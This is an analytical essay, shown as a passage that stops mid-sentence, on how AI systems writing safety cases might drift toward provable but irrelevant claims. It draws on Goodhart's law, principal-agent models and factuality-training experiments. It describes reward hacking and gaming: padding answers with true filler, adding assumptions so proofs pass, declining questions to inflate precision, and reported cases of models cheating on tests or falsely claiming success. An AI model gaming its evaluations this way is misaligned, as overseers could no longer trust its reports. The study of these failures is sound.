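# Drift toward provable but irrelevant claims when AI systems write safety arguments

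## Safety cases that mix proofs with other evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice from the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965, to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. More recently, the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Safety engineers call a case "paper safety" when it has become a bureaucratic exercise in rubber-stamping its own conclusion.

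A safety case can include computer-checked mathematical proofs as part of its evidence. AI systems now write such proofs, and they may come to write safety cases too. If an AI author is rewarded for claims that a machine can check, its safety cases could fill up with statements that are proved but almost irrelevant to whether the system is safe. How serious that would be depends on what proofs contribute to a safety case.

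### From the top-level claim down to the evidence

The conclusion of a safety case is its top-level claim. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the support for it as made up of claims, which are statements that can be true or false; evidence, such as test results; and arguments, which are the rules that connect the evidence to the claims. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) arrange these as a tree, with the top-level claim at the root, narrower claims branching off it and evidence at the leaves. They hold that the narrower claims should together imply the claim above them. When the narrower claims cover a list of components or hazards, they imply the claim above only if the list is complete, so the list's completeness is another claim that needs evidence.

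Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence into seven families, including tests, structured expert judgement and formal methods such as machine-checked proof. Most AI safety cases rely on tests. A mixed argument uses formal proof to support some claims and tests or judgement to support others.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines theory and experiment to argue for the safety of an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The company would train the system through debate, a game in which two AI systems argue and a human judge decides who is right. Theory would have to show that a system playing the game nearly as well as possible is mostly honest. Experiments would have to show that training had brought the system to that level, and further claims deal with the errors that remain once it is in use. In *Scaling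 Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau would prefer a full proof that a model obeys its specification on any input, but relies on theory plus experiment because such a proof looks hard.

A smaller case is easier to follow in detail. Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software largely on its own, work on the company's servers. The agent gets a restricted workspace, a single folder, and an access-control program decides which of its file requests to grant. The top-level claim is that the agent will do the company no serious harm while it works there. The safety case names two ways in which it could do such harm: by getting at files outside the workspace, such as customer records, and by submitting code with something harmful hidden in it. The argument rests on these claims:

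- The access claim: the access-control program refuses every file request outside the workspace. The engineers have proved this, and a computer has checked the proof.
- The red-team claim: testers who tried hard to provoke the agent (a red team) found no harmful code in anything it submitted.
- The completeness claim: the list of ways to do harm is complete. Experts who studied the set-up have judged it so.

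### What a verifier guarantees

A verifier is a program that checks whether a proof or another program meets its formal statement. For software, that statement is the specification, which describes what the program must do in a language precise enough for a machine to check. If the check succeeds, the program meets its specification on every input the specification allows, including ones no tester would think of.

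This guarantee has held up well in practice. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the innermost layer of software on a computer, with some of the most thorough proofs in existence. According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, small defects turned up in every class of code that the proof leaves out.

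The pattern recurs in software that AI agents have built and verified themselves, such as a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break this version with more than 105 million automated test runs. The runs exposed no memory fault in the verified code, but they exposed two bugs elsewhere. One was in the archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about, and the other was in the runtime that Lean programs depend on.

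Even for verified code, the guarantee reaches only as far as the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list, where the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes verification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The verifier cannot detect the error because it never receives the English requirement. The same researchers took 182 formal contracts in the verification language Dafny that pass verification but do not match their English descriptions. The collection they drew on includes only mismatches that verify, so the figure does not measure how often this happens, but it does show that verification alone does not catch such mismatches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore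 AI Safety Institute, 2026) likewise separates defining a system's purpose from assessing whether it works as specified.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a claim close to the access claim for real software. It shows that PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents, permits file reads only inside a configured workspace folder. The proof allows for any action the AI might attempt, so the result holds however capable or malicious the AI is. The proof also assumes that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface. The guarantee doesn't cover bugs in the operating system or hardware, or deception and untruthfulness, which depend on what the AI's words mean.

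Moon and Varshney name three ways a failure could still occur. The proof could fail, an effect could bypass the interface, or the formal policy could leave out part of what people meant by safety. The verifier catches only a failed proof.

### Relevance

How far the access claim should reassure the company depends on its relevance, which is how much the truth of a claim should change belief in the top-level claim. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its negation, not just fit the claim. Their example is a test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether a result is correct. If the requirements have changed since the previous version of a system, the oracle's good performance on that version is not evidence that it is sound for the changed requirements, though it would look like strong evidence to someone unaware of the change.

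The same idea yields a measure of relevance, which compares how likely a claim is to hold if the system is safe with how likely it is to hold if the system is unsafe:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{P(\text{claim holds} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{claim holds} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the system is safe by such a ratio to give the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The statistician I. J. Good defined the logarithm of the ratio as the "weight of evidence", an idea that goes back to his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing.

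Suppose the company starts out 90% confident that the agent is safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. This figure and the ones below are invented for illustration. The access claim holds in every safe system and in 95% of unsafe ones, because competent engineers will usually get a small access-control program right whether or not the agent behind it is dangerous. Learning that the claim holds therefore multiplies the odds by 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05. The odds rise to roughly 9.5 to 1, and confidence rises to about 90.5%.

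The red-team test is much less certain. Suppose 90% of safe systems pass it (the rest fail because of false alarms) and 20% of unsafe systems also pass. The likelihood ratio is then 4.5, so a pass raises the odds of safety from 9:1 to 40.5:1, and confidence rises to about 97.6%.

So the proof settles its claim beyond reasonable doubt but reduces doubt about safety by only half a percentage point, while the fallible test reduces it by more than seven. It would take about thirty proved claims like the access claim to match the test, and each would have to rule out another twentieth of the remaining unsafe systems. A proof that rules out only systems already excluded would add nothing.

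The access claim is still necessary despite its low ratio. It holds in every safe system, so a single counterexample would refute the whole case. The claim's relevance also depends on which faults are likely. If leaky access control were the fault in half of all unsafe systems, the same proof would raise confidence from 90% to 94.7%.

Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting exact numbers on such judgements and prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high. Rough grades are enough for most purposes, because the point is to ask how often the claim would hold in an unsafe system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Bloomfield and Rushby's measures to the most capable AI systems.

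### Coverage

Unlike relevance, which applies to a single claim, coverage applies to the whole argument and is the share of the ways a system could cause harm that the argument addresses. The company's argument has full coverage of its own list, since the access claim addresses one entry and the red-team claim addresses the other.

Suppose a reviewer points out that the agent could also send the workspace's contents over the network, use a password left in a file there, or delete the team's work. None of these requires a file from outside the workspace or harmful code in a submission. Coverage is then two hazards in five, so the completeness claim is false, although the proof is as sound as before. No verifier could have caught the omission, because no formal statement in the case lists everything that can go wrong in a company.

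Simply counting the ways of doing harm that a safety case addresses is a crude measure of coverage. They differ in likelihood and severity, and an author can split them finely or lump them together, so a reviewer may want to weight them. The count also includes those addressed only by weak claims, so coverage cannot substitute for relevance. Lee and colleagues found that many AI safety cases do not specify the coverage of their evidence.

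### Four ways a proved claim can fail to matter

The access claim is slightly relevant. Other proved claims are irrelevant, or far less relevant than they appear, and this can happen in four ways.

A vacuous claim holds whatever the system does, for example because its condition never arises. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a service that checks AI agents' requests against written rules. Its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of a faulty rule that permits refunds of up to 1,000 dollars to customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum. No customer has two tiers, so the rule permits nothing. One could prove that every refund granted under this rule respects the limit, but the claim would be vacuous. AWS's analysis flags this rule, but subtler cases go undetected. Moon and Varshney had an AI system write formal specifications,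 and in one set-up it left blank a field that should have recorded the agent's privileged actions. The safety condition applied to every entry in that field, so with no entries it always held, and the specification passed all their checks.

A weak specification is one that faulty systems also satisfy, as the empty list satisfies the sorting specification. A specification for the company's access-control program might require it to refuse any request whose file path does not begin with the name of the workspace. On most operating systems, a path can begin in one folder and then leave it, because two dots mean "one level up". A program that grants such requests meets the specification but gives out the customer records. The proved claim still excludes the crudest failures, but it excludes fewer unsafe systems than a reader of the English summary would suppose.

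Other proofs are about a simplified substitute for the system. Neural networks compute with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that an analysis which treats them as real numbers reaches conclusions that are "completely irrelevant". That is probably too harsh as a general rule, since an analyst can sometimes bound the rounding error and carry the result back to the real network. Without that step, the theorem applies only to the simplified network. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the kernel's confidentiality proof covers only the channels in its hardware model, and that real hardware has others, including timing channels. The company's proof might likewise model a server that handles one request at a time, while on the real server another process can swap a file after the server checks it and before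 the server opens it.

Finally, a claim can be sound, strong and about the real program but still be filler, meaning that the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The claim that the access-control program stamps every request with the correct date may be provable, but it is filler in a case about whether the agent will do harm. Whether a claim is filler depends on the question. One of the main theorems about the verified zlib guarantees that compressing less than a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it gives back the original. This is exactly what a user worried about corrupted backups needs, but it gives almost nothing to a user worried about a malicious file from a stranger, because that file need not have come from the compressor.

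### Drift, false claims and broken verifiers

Drift is a shift in an author's argument toward claims that are easy to verify and away from those the conclusion depends on. AI systems that write safety cases might drift if their rewards favoured checked claims, and a reviewer might not be able to tell. In the company's case, a drifted argument might contain forty theorems about the access-control program, a page on the red-team runs and one sentence asserting that the list of harms is complete. The theorems could all be true of the program that actually runs on the servers.

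A filler claim, which is provable but irrelevant, differs from both a lie and an exploited bug in the verifier. An author who reports red-team runs that never took place has made a false claim, and a reviewer can expose it by asking for the records. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a verifier bug, a since-repaired fault outside Lean's core that made a bogus proof look checked. Better checking addresses bugs of that sort. Lean keeps its trusted core small, and Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of it, so a reviewer can run a proof through more than one, but a filler claim would pass them all. seL4's developers, who use a different proof assistant, tell readers who are worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, because those are more likely to cause trouble.

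## Why an AI author might favour claims that are easy to prove

An AI system can fill a safety case with filler without any malice if someone rewards or selects for checked claims, and these are easier to produce than the claims the conclusion depends on. The theory of such incentives is older than modern AI and comes largely from economics, where the usual subjects are teachers, builders and salespeople.

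### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a proxy for it, and sorts the failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones. For safety cases, the regulator is the company or reviewer who accepts them, the goal is strong support for the top-level claim, and the proxy might be the number of claims a verifier has checked.

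Regressional failure occurs when a score is an imperfect proxy, such as the goal plus random noise, because choosing the highest scores also favours cases that the noise happened to raise. If support and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal spread, a safety case that scores ten points above average gives, on average, only five points more support than the average case. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that regressional failure is the easiest variant to beat because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. The highest-scoring case is still likely to give more support than a random one, so noise alone would make the chosen case weaker than its score suggests but wouldn't cause drift.

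Extremal failures are more serious for proofs. In these failures, a proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but stops doing so when optimisation pushes it into extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which can read too low in winds beyond their design limits. Machine-checked proofs used to require scarce specialists, so a safety case with many of them probably came from a careful and well-funded team, and a reviewer could infer something about the rest of the work from the number of proofs. A reviewer can't make that inference when the author is an AI system that can write a hundred proofs overnight.

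In a causal failure, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who raises students' grades by hand changes the measure without teaching them anything. Likewise, if careful engineering leads to both safe systems and proofs, a rule that every safety case must contain twenty proofs adds proofs without making the engineering more careful.

Adversarial failures involve someone else with a different aim. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, an author who earns credit for each theorem can split one theorem into ten.

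El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that over-optimising a proxy is either useless for the goal or actively harmful to it, depending on the tail of the gap between the two, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Long tails make harm more likely. The number of proved claims looks like a bad proxy in this respect, because an AI system can produce true but trivial lemmas almost without limit while they lend the conclusion almost no support.

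### Rewarding the task that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a reason why more proofs should mean less of anything else, which Goodhart's law does not explain. They model an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills tested. In the model, the critics are right whenever the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's time.

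Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a South Carolina teacher who cheated by giving her students test answers. Drift is more like what an honest teacher does when she stops setting essays.

The model also gives the best reward for the measured task. Let task 1 be the measured one and task 2 the unmeasured one, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on each. $C$ is the worker's cost of effort. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ describes how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. The best reward per unit of measured performance is

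$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

where $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement. The subtraction in the numerator is the cost of diverted effort: each extra unit of work on task 1 draws $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units away from task 2, and each of those was worth $B_2$.

A verifier measures proofs with almost no noise. Setting $\sigma^2$ to zero makes the denominator 1 but leaves the numerator unchanged. So even with perfect checking, the best reward for a proof is less than the proof is worth, because rewarding proof displaces testing, which the verifier does not measure. If a unit of testing is worth twice as much as a unit of proof, and each extra unit of proof displaces half a unit of testing, the best reward for proof is zero, however accurate the verifier is.

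Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar result for home repairs. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works, and the job is worthless without some care. The best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. This works because the model assumes that contractors will do some careful work without extra pay. A flat reward would work for an AI author only if its earlier training had inclined it to do the unmeasured work well.

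They also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A company could reward one AI system for writing proofs that pass the verifier and have another, whose reward does not depend on the verifier, decide which claims need support. A single author would then no longer have to split its effort between the two tasks, although someone would still have to divide the budget between the two systems.

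### A worked example

Suppose the company with the coding agent has an AI system write its safety case, with ten units of effort available. The risk that the agent will do serious harm starts at 10%. These figures are again invented. In this example, the work lowers the risk itself because the company fixes the faults that the work reveals.

A unit of formal work produces a checked claim and earns 1 credit. The first unit proves the access claim and reduces the risk by 1 percentage point. Further units prove other true claims about the same small program but don't reduce the risk. A unit of empirical work, such as red-teaming, earns 0.3 credits but reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points.

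An author that maximises credit does ten units of formal work, which earns 10 credits and leaves the risk at 9%. An author that minimises risk does one unit of formal work and nine of empirical work, which earns 3.7 credits and reduces the risk to 4.5%. With a hundred units of effort, the credit-maximising author would earn 100 credits, but the risk would still be 9%.

The harm occurs even if no one is fooled. A reviewer who realises that the surplus proofs don't lower the risk will correctly put it at 9% and may refuse to let the agent run, but the testing that would have reduced the risk to 4.5% still hasn't been done.

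Giving credit only for relevant proofs corrects this incentive if the judge of relevance is reliable enough. The first proof then earns 1 credit and the other nine earn nothing, so the author maximises credit with one unit of formal work and nine of testing. However, the author now also gains by influencing the judge. If the judge wrongly accepts an irrelevant proof with probability $p$, each irrelevant proof earns $p$ credits on average, compared with 0.3 for a unit of testing. Once $p$ exceeds 0.3, the author again maximises credit by writing only proofs.

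| How the company gives credit | What earns the most credit | Expected credits | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every checked claim | 10 formal | 10 | 9% |
| For relevant proofs only, with no errors by the judge | 1 formal, 9 empirical | 3.7 | 4.5% |
| For relevant proofs only, but the judge accepts 20% of irrelevant ones | 1 formal, 9 empirical | 3.7 | 4.5% |
| For relevant proofs only, but the judge accepts 40% of irrelevant ones | 10 formal | 4.6 | 9% |

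The judge therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but its error rate will rise if the author learns which descriptions make a proof sound relevant.

Real authors may care about more than credit. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI systems that behave as if they were pursuing both the reward, with weight λ, and what the developer really wants, with weight 1 − λ. They call λ the alignment gap and prove that for any λ between 0 and 1, an AI system with limited resources puts too little effort into the qualities that its evaluation leaves out.

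In the worked example, suppose one credit counts as much as one point of risk. A surplus proof is then worth λ to the author, and a unit of testing is worth 0.3λ + 0.5(1 − λ). Testing is worth more when λ is below about 0.42, so an author that gives a fair amount of weight to credit would still write the best possible case. Above that value, the author switches entirely to proofs. The switch is abrupt because every unit of testing in the example is equally useful. With diminishing returns, which Wang and Huang assume, effort shifts gradually.

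Wang and Huang's theorem predicts the direction of drift but not its size, which could be negligible for an author with a small λ. The distortion shrinks when measured and unmeasured qualities improve together. For example, work on the access-control proof might lead the author to notice other ways out of the workspace. The theorem does not apply if the evaluation covers everything that matters. They think full coverage is technically possible in formal verification but unrealistic for AI in general.

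### Training, selection and revision

The pressure on an AI author to favour claims that are easy to prove can come from training, from the choice among finished drafts, or from revising a draft until it passes. It can exist even if nobody pays the AI in credits.

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If including claims that have been checked raises the score, the model learns to favour them, and it may continue to do so in safety cases that nobody scores. Training experiments are needed to measure how strong this tendency becomes.

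Selecting among drafts can produce drift even if the model doesn't change. Suppose an author with no preference for proofs writes ten drafts of the company's safety case, devoting from one to ten units to formal work and the rest to testing. The average risk across the drafts is 6.75%. If the company chooses the draft with the most credits, it gets the one made up entirely of proofs, which has a risk of 9%. Retraining the author to be more honest would not fix this, because the bias comes from how the company chooses the draft.

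Revising a single draft can also lead an author to a claim that is easier to prove. Suppose the author tries to prove that the access-control program refuses every request outside the workspace, and the verifier rejects the proof because a path containing two dots can lead out of the folder. The author could repair the program, or it could add an assumption that no path contains two dots, which takes one line and makes the proof pass. The new theorem is true, but it leaves out the requests that made the original claim fail. An author with no interest in credit could do this simply because it was told to continue until the verifier accepts. Some added assumptions are reasonable, for instance if another program already removes such paths, but a reviewer who sees only the final theorem may have trouble telling whether this one is.

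Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selection from intervention, and the distinction also applies to drafts of a safety argument, though they do not discuss drafts themselves. Selecting among existing drafts can only favour the wrong one. Revising a draft intervenes on the thing being measured, so it can turn a failed proof into a successful one without making the system any safer.

### Where the reviewers' mistakes collect

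This would matter less if reviewers were good at judging relevance. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they will be. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into making their own successors safe. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, such as a safety case, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be compelling and catastrophically wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

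They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, lack such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement on them is systematically flawed. In the company's safety case, proving the access claim is crisp, while judging whether the list of possible harms is complete is fuzzy and probably hard to supervise.

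Training on human approval makes errors about what a proof implies harder to find, because it discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they tend to miss. Suppose an AI author's drafts contain five errors in proofs and five in judgements about what the proofs imply. If the verifier catches all five proof errors and reviewers catch one of the judgement errors, the safety case looks cleaner than before but still contains four errors of judgement.

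Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems make mistakes that human reviewers would not think to look for. For example, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. They cite developers' 2026 tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that current systems produce misleading work under pressure. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The figures show that models sometimes try to fake success, but they cannot show how many errors escape review, because the developers caught these cases.

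Hard judgements are often broken into easier ones, as in debate, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the pieces will still be judgements of relevance. Their example is an experiment on a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study that flaw. Someone has to decide how much the experiment reveals about whether the next agent is scheming, and a mistake there could invalidate every assessment that cites the experiment. Similarly, if a safety case contains forty theorems about an access-control program, someone still has to judge how much each theorem matters. Decomposition helps if the smaller questions are easier than the original, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often they are. Decomposition also doesn't settle how to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

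Bowkis and colleagues do not predict a shift toward proofs as such, but they expect reviewers to be weak at the sort of judgement needed to assess relevance. This weakness bears on drift because extra proofs help an AI author only if reviewers misjudge relevance often enough.

### The case for starting with checkable work

The argument for drift works only if four conditions all hold. Credit, selection or revision must depend more on what the verifier accepts than on what the conclusion needs. The author must respond to that pressure. Provable but irrelevant claims must be easy to produce, and reviewers must let enough of them through. A company that didn't count proofs and whose reviewers judged relevance well would have little reason to expect drift.

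In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for starting with work that people can check. Carlsmith classifies research by how people evaluate it rather than by the skill it takes. Some research aims to improve a number. Other research, as in physics or mathematics, can be tested by experiment or formal methods, and people have a good record of judging it. People can evaluate the remaining kind, conceptual research, only by thinking and arguing about it, and their record there is much weaker. Einstein's theory of relativity is not conceptual in this sense, because observations and mathematics could test it.

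Carlsmith's plan is to automate the checkable research first, up to the level of the best human experts, and then use that research to help automate the rest. AI systems could run large numbers of experiments on debate and other ways of supervising hard judgements, study models' internal workings, and test whether models that behave well where people can check them also behave well elsewhere. Favouring checkable claims would then be a reasonable way to begin, as long as the effort went into better methods of judging everything else. But Carlsmith puts more weight on experiment than on formal methods, so the plan gives less support to an author that writes only proofs.

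Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree less about safety cases than the titles of their papers suggest. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. They disagree about whether success on checkable work will carry over to that task. Carlsmith has to assume that experiments can show which supervision methods work for conceptual questions, and concedes that such experiments are harder when nobody knows the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues answer that a training task is only as good as the evaluation behind it. For example, a model that learns to predict the results of honesty tests has learned about honesty only if the tests measure it. They still propose experiments that could help with this problem, such as testing supervision methods on questions that experts can answer but the supervisors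 cannot.

Proofs might also free reviewers to work on harder questions. Suppose a reviewer has twenty hours, and checking the access-control program by hand would take ten. If a verifier checks it instead, the reviewer can spend those ten hours looking for harms missing from the list. This assumes the author doesn't use up the saved time by adding more claims. If the author adds forty theorems, a verifier can check the proofs, but someone still has to read what each theorem states, which would take ten hours at fifteen minutes each.

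Finally, a model trained to be honest might volunteer what it has not shown. It could open the company's safety case by stating that the proofs cover only the access-control program and that nobody has tested whether the list of harms is complete. This would help the reviewer more than another theorem. But avoiding false statements is not enough for this. The model also has to recognise the gap and treat omitting it as misleading. If the company marks down drafts that admit gaps, it will train or select for authors that keep quiet about them.

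## Training experiments that reward checked claims

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains an AI system to write whole safety cases and uses a proof checker to set the reward. The closest experiments reward a model for smaller pieces of checkable writing. In some, the model answers factual questions and gets more reward when evidence supports its claims. In others, it writes programs, specifications or rules, and a formal checker determines the reward. These experiments can show whether rewarding checked claims changes what a model claims, as the incentive model predicts.

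These experiments are relevant to safety cases only to the extent that they let the model choose what to claim, as anyone writing a safety case constantly does. A model that has to prove a fixed theorem can fail or cheat, but it can't drift toward provable but irrelevant claims.

### Answers rewarded for the share of supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to give long answers to factual questions. They scored the answers with VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each one and has a language model decide whether the results support it. The share of claims with support is the answer's precision. Their full reward for a properly formatted answer is

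$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that the evidence supports. The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, $W$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 if it doesn't, which is meant to keep answers relevant and useful. By changing the weights λ and μ, Chen and colleagues could switch the detail and relevance terms on and off and leave the rest of the training alone.

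They then tested each version on six sets of questions. Besides precision, they measured a win rate, which is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no change in overall quality.

| What the reward covered | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
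| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with more weight on detail (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers far more accurate but somewhat worse. Adding a reward for detail made them more accurate still, even though a longer answer gives a model more chances to be wrong. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Such statements are easy to get right, so they raise both precision and detail.

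The clearest example comes from their early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. (Wildes was the lawyer who defended John Lennon against deportation.) Such facts can raise the precision term in the formula. If the model had made ten claims about Wildes and the evidence supported five, the term would be 5/11, or 0.45. Adding ten true sentences about immigration law would raise it to 15/21, or 0.71, without telling the reader anything more about Wildes.

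Replacing the reward for detail with one for relevance kept almost all of the gain in precision and brought the win rate above 50%. When the reward included all three terms and weighted detail heavily, the win rate fell below 50% again. The relevance term helps, but a strong enough reward for the number of checked claims can outweigh it.

These runs differ only in their rewards, so they are the best available evidence that rewarding supported claims changes what a model says. The effect on relevance is harder to measure because a win rate reflects every feature of an answer that affects GPT-4o's judgment. Chen and colleagues had no human check the results, because checking long answers by hand is expensive, and they do not report how many of the added claims were irrelevant.

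### The same reward with less training

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the same base model with five published methods for making models more factual, including the one from Chen and colleagues, and counted irrelevant claims. They defined filler as any supported claim that did not address the prompt. Even with the relevance term in the reward, 36% of the trained model's biographies contained at least one filler claim. Biographies with more filler tended to earn more reward.

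Some of the answers resemble the one about Wildes. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said that it might not have any information about him, explained what garden designers do, and named a few famous ones. The precision term gave this answer 0.93, the same score thirteen claims would get if the evidence supported all of them. Asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Both answers come from a first run that left out the relevance term, but with the weight used here, that term could have subtracted at most 0.1.

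The effect of that weight depends heavily on whether the model knows the subject. In Chen and colleagues' runs with the relevance term, the average answer had 29 supported claims and about 11 unsupported ones. A model starting from that average would have to add more than twenty filler claims to offset the loss of the judge's preference. A model that knows nothing about the subject has little reward to lose. If two of its ten guesses about Suarez were right, it would earn 0.18 for precision, so switching to generalities about gardening would gain it 0.75.

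Every method that produced long answers had filler in 36% to 46% of its biographies, so the 36% for this reward is at the bottom of the range and does not show that training caused the filler. Amatya and colleagues trained with this reward for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and adjusted a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The reward hardly rose during the run. Their counts of supported claims, before and after removing the irrelevant ones, imply that the untrained model averaged 1.4 filler claims per biography and the trained model 1.1. On a set of more general requests for facts, the averages were 4.0 and 4.4. The run showed almost no drift, but it was too short to have shown much.

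The study is more useful as a warning about measurement. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, measured precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general requests. The untrained model lost about 7 and 13 points, so standard scores overstate precision even for models that nobody has trained to produce filler. These drops are upper limits because a language model decided which claims were irrelevant, and it often removed claims that the researchers would have kept. Two of them checked a sample of 300 claims and agreed with only 55% of its decisions to remove a claim, compared with 99% of its decisions to keep one.

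A model can also improve its score by attempting less. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct short answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and gives 1 for declining to answer. A model that has probability $p$ of being right scores $3p - 1$ on average by trying, so it should decline unless $p$ is above two thirds. Amatya and colleagues tested the version released by KnowRL's developers on 500 questions. Training raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the share it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number it got right fell from nine to two. An AI writing a safety case could similarly raise its share of supported claims by leaving out the hazards it can't deal with. This would reduce the safety case's coverage, and a reviewer looking for filler would not detect the omission.

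### Padding an explanation with true but idle reasons

Both groups relied on language models to judge relevance. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can calculate relevance exactly. A set of access-control rules decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's request, using ten features such as the tool, the target and the agent's role. A model with four billion parameters has to explain each decision by naming the features that led to it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, a program can check them all and list every minimal reason for a decision, meaning a set of features that settles the decision but would not if any feature were removed.

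Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model against several imperfect checkers while the exact program scored every answer in the background. One checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. If the company's access-control program refuses a request because the file is outside the workspace, an explanation that cites the file's location passes this test. An explanation that also cites the agent's role, the tool and any earlier violations passes too, because adding facts to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient. The checker is right that the longer explanation is sufficient, even though the extra features are irrelevant to the refusal.

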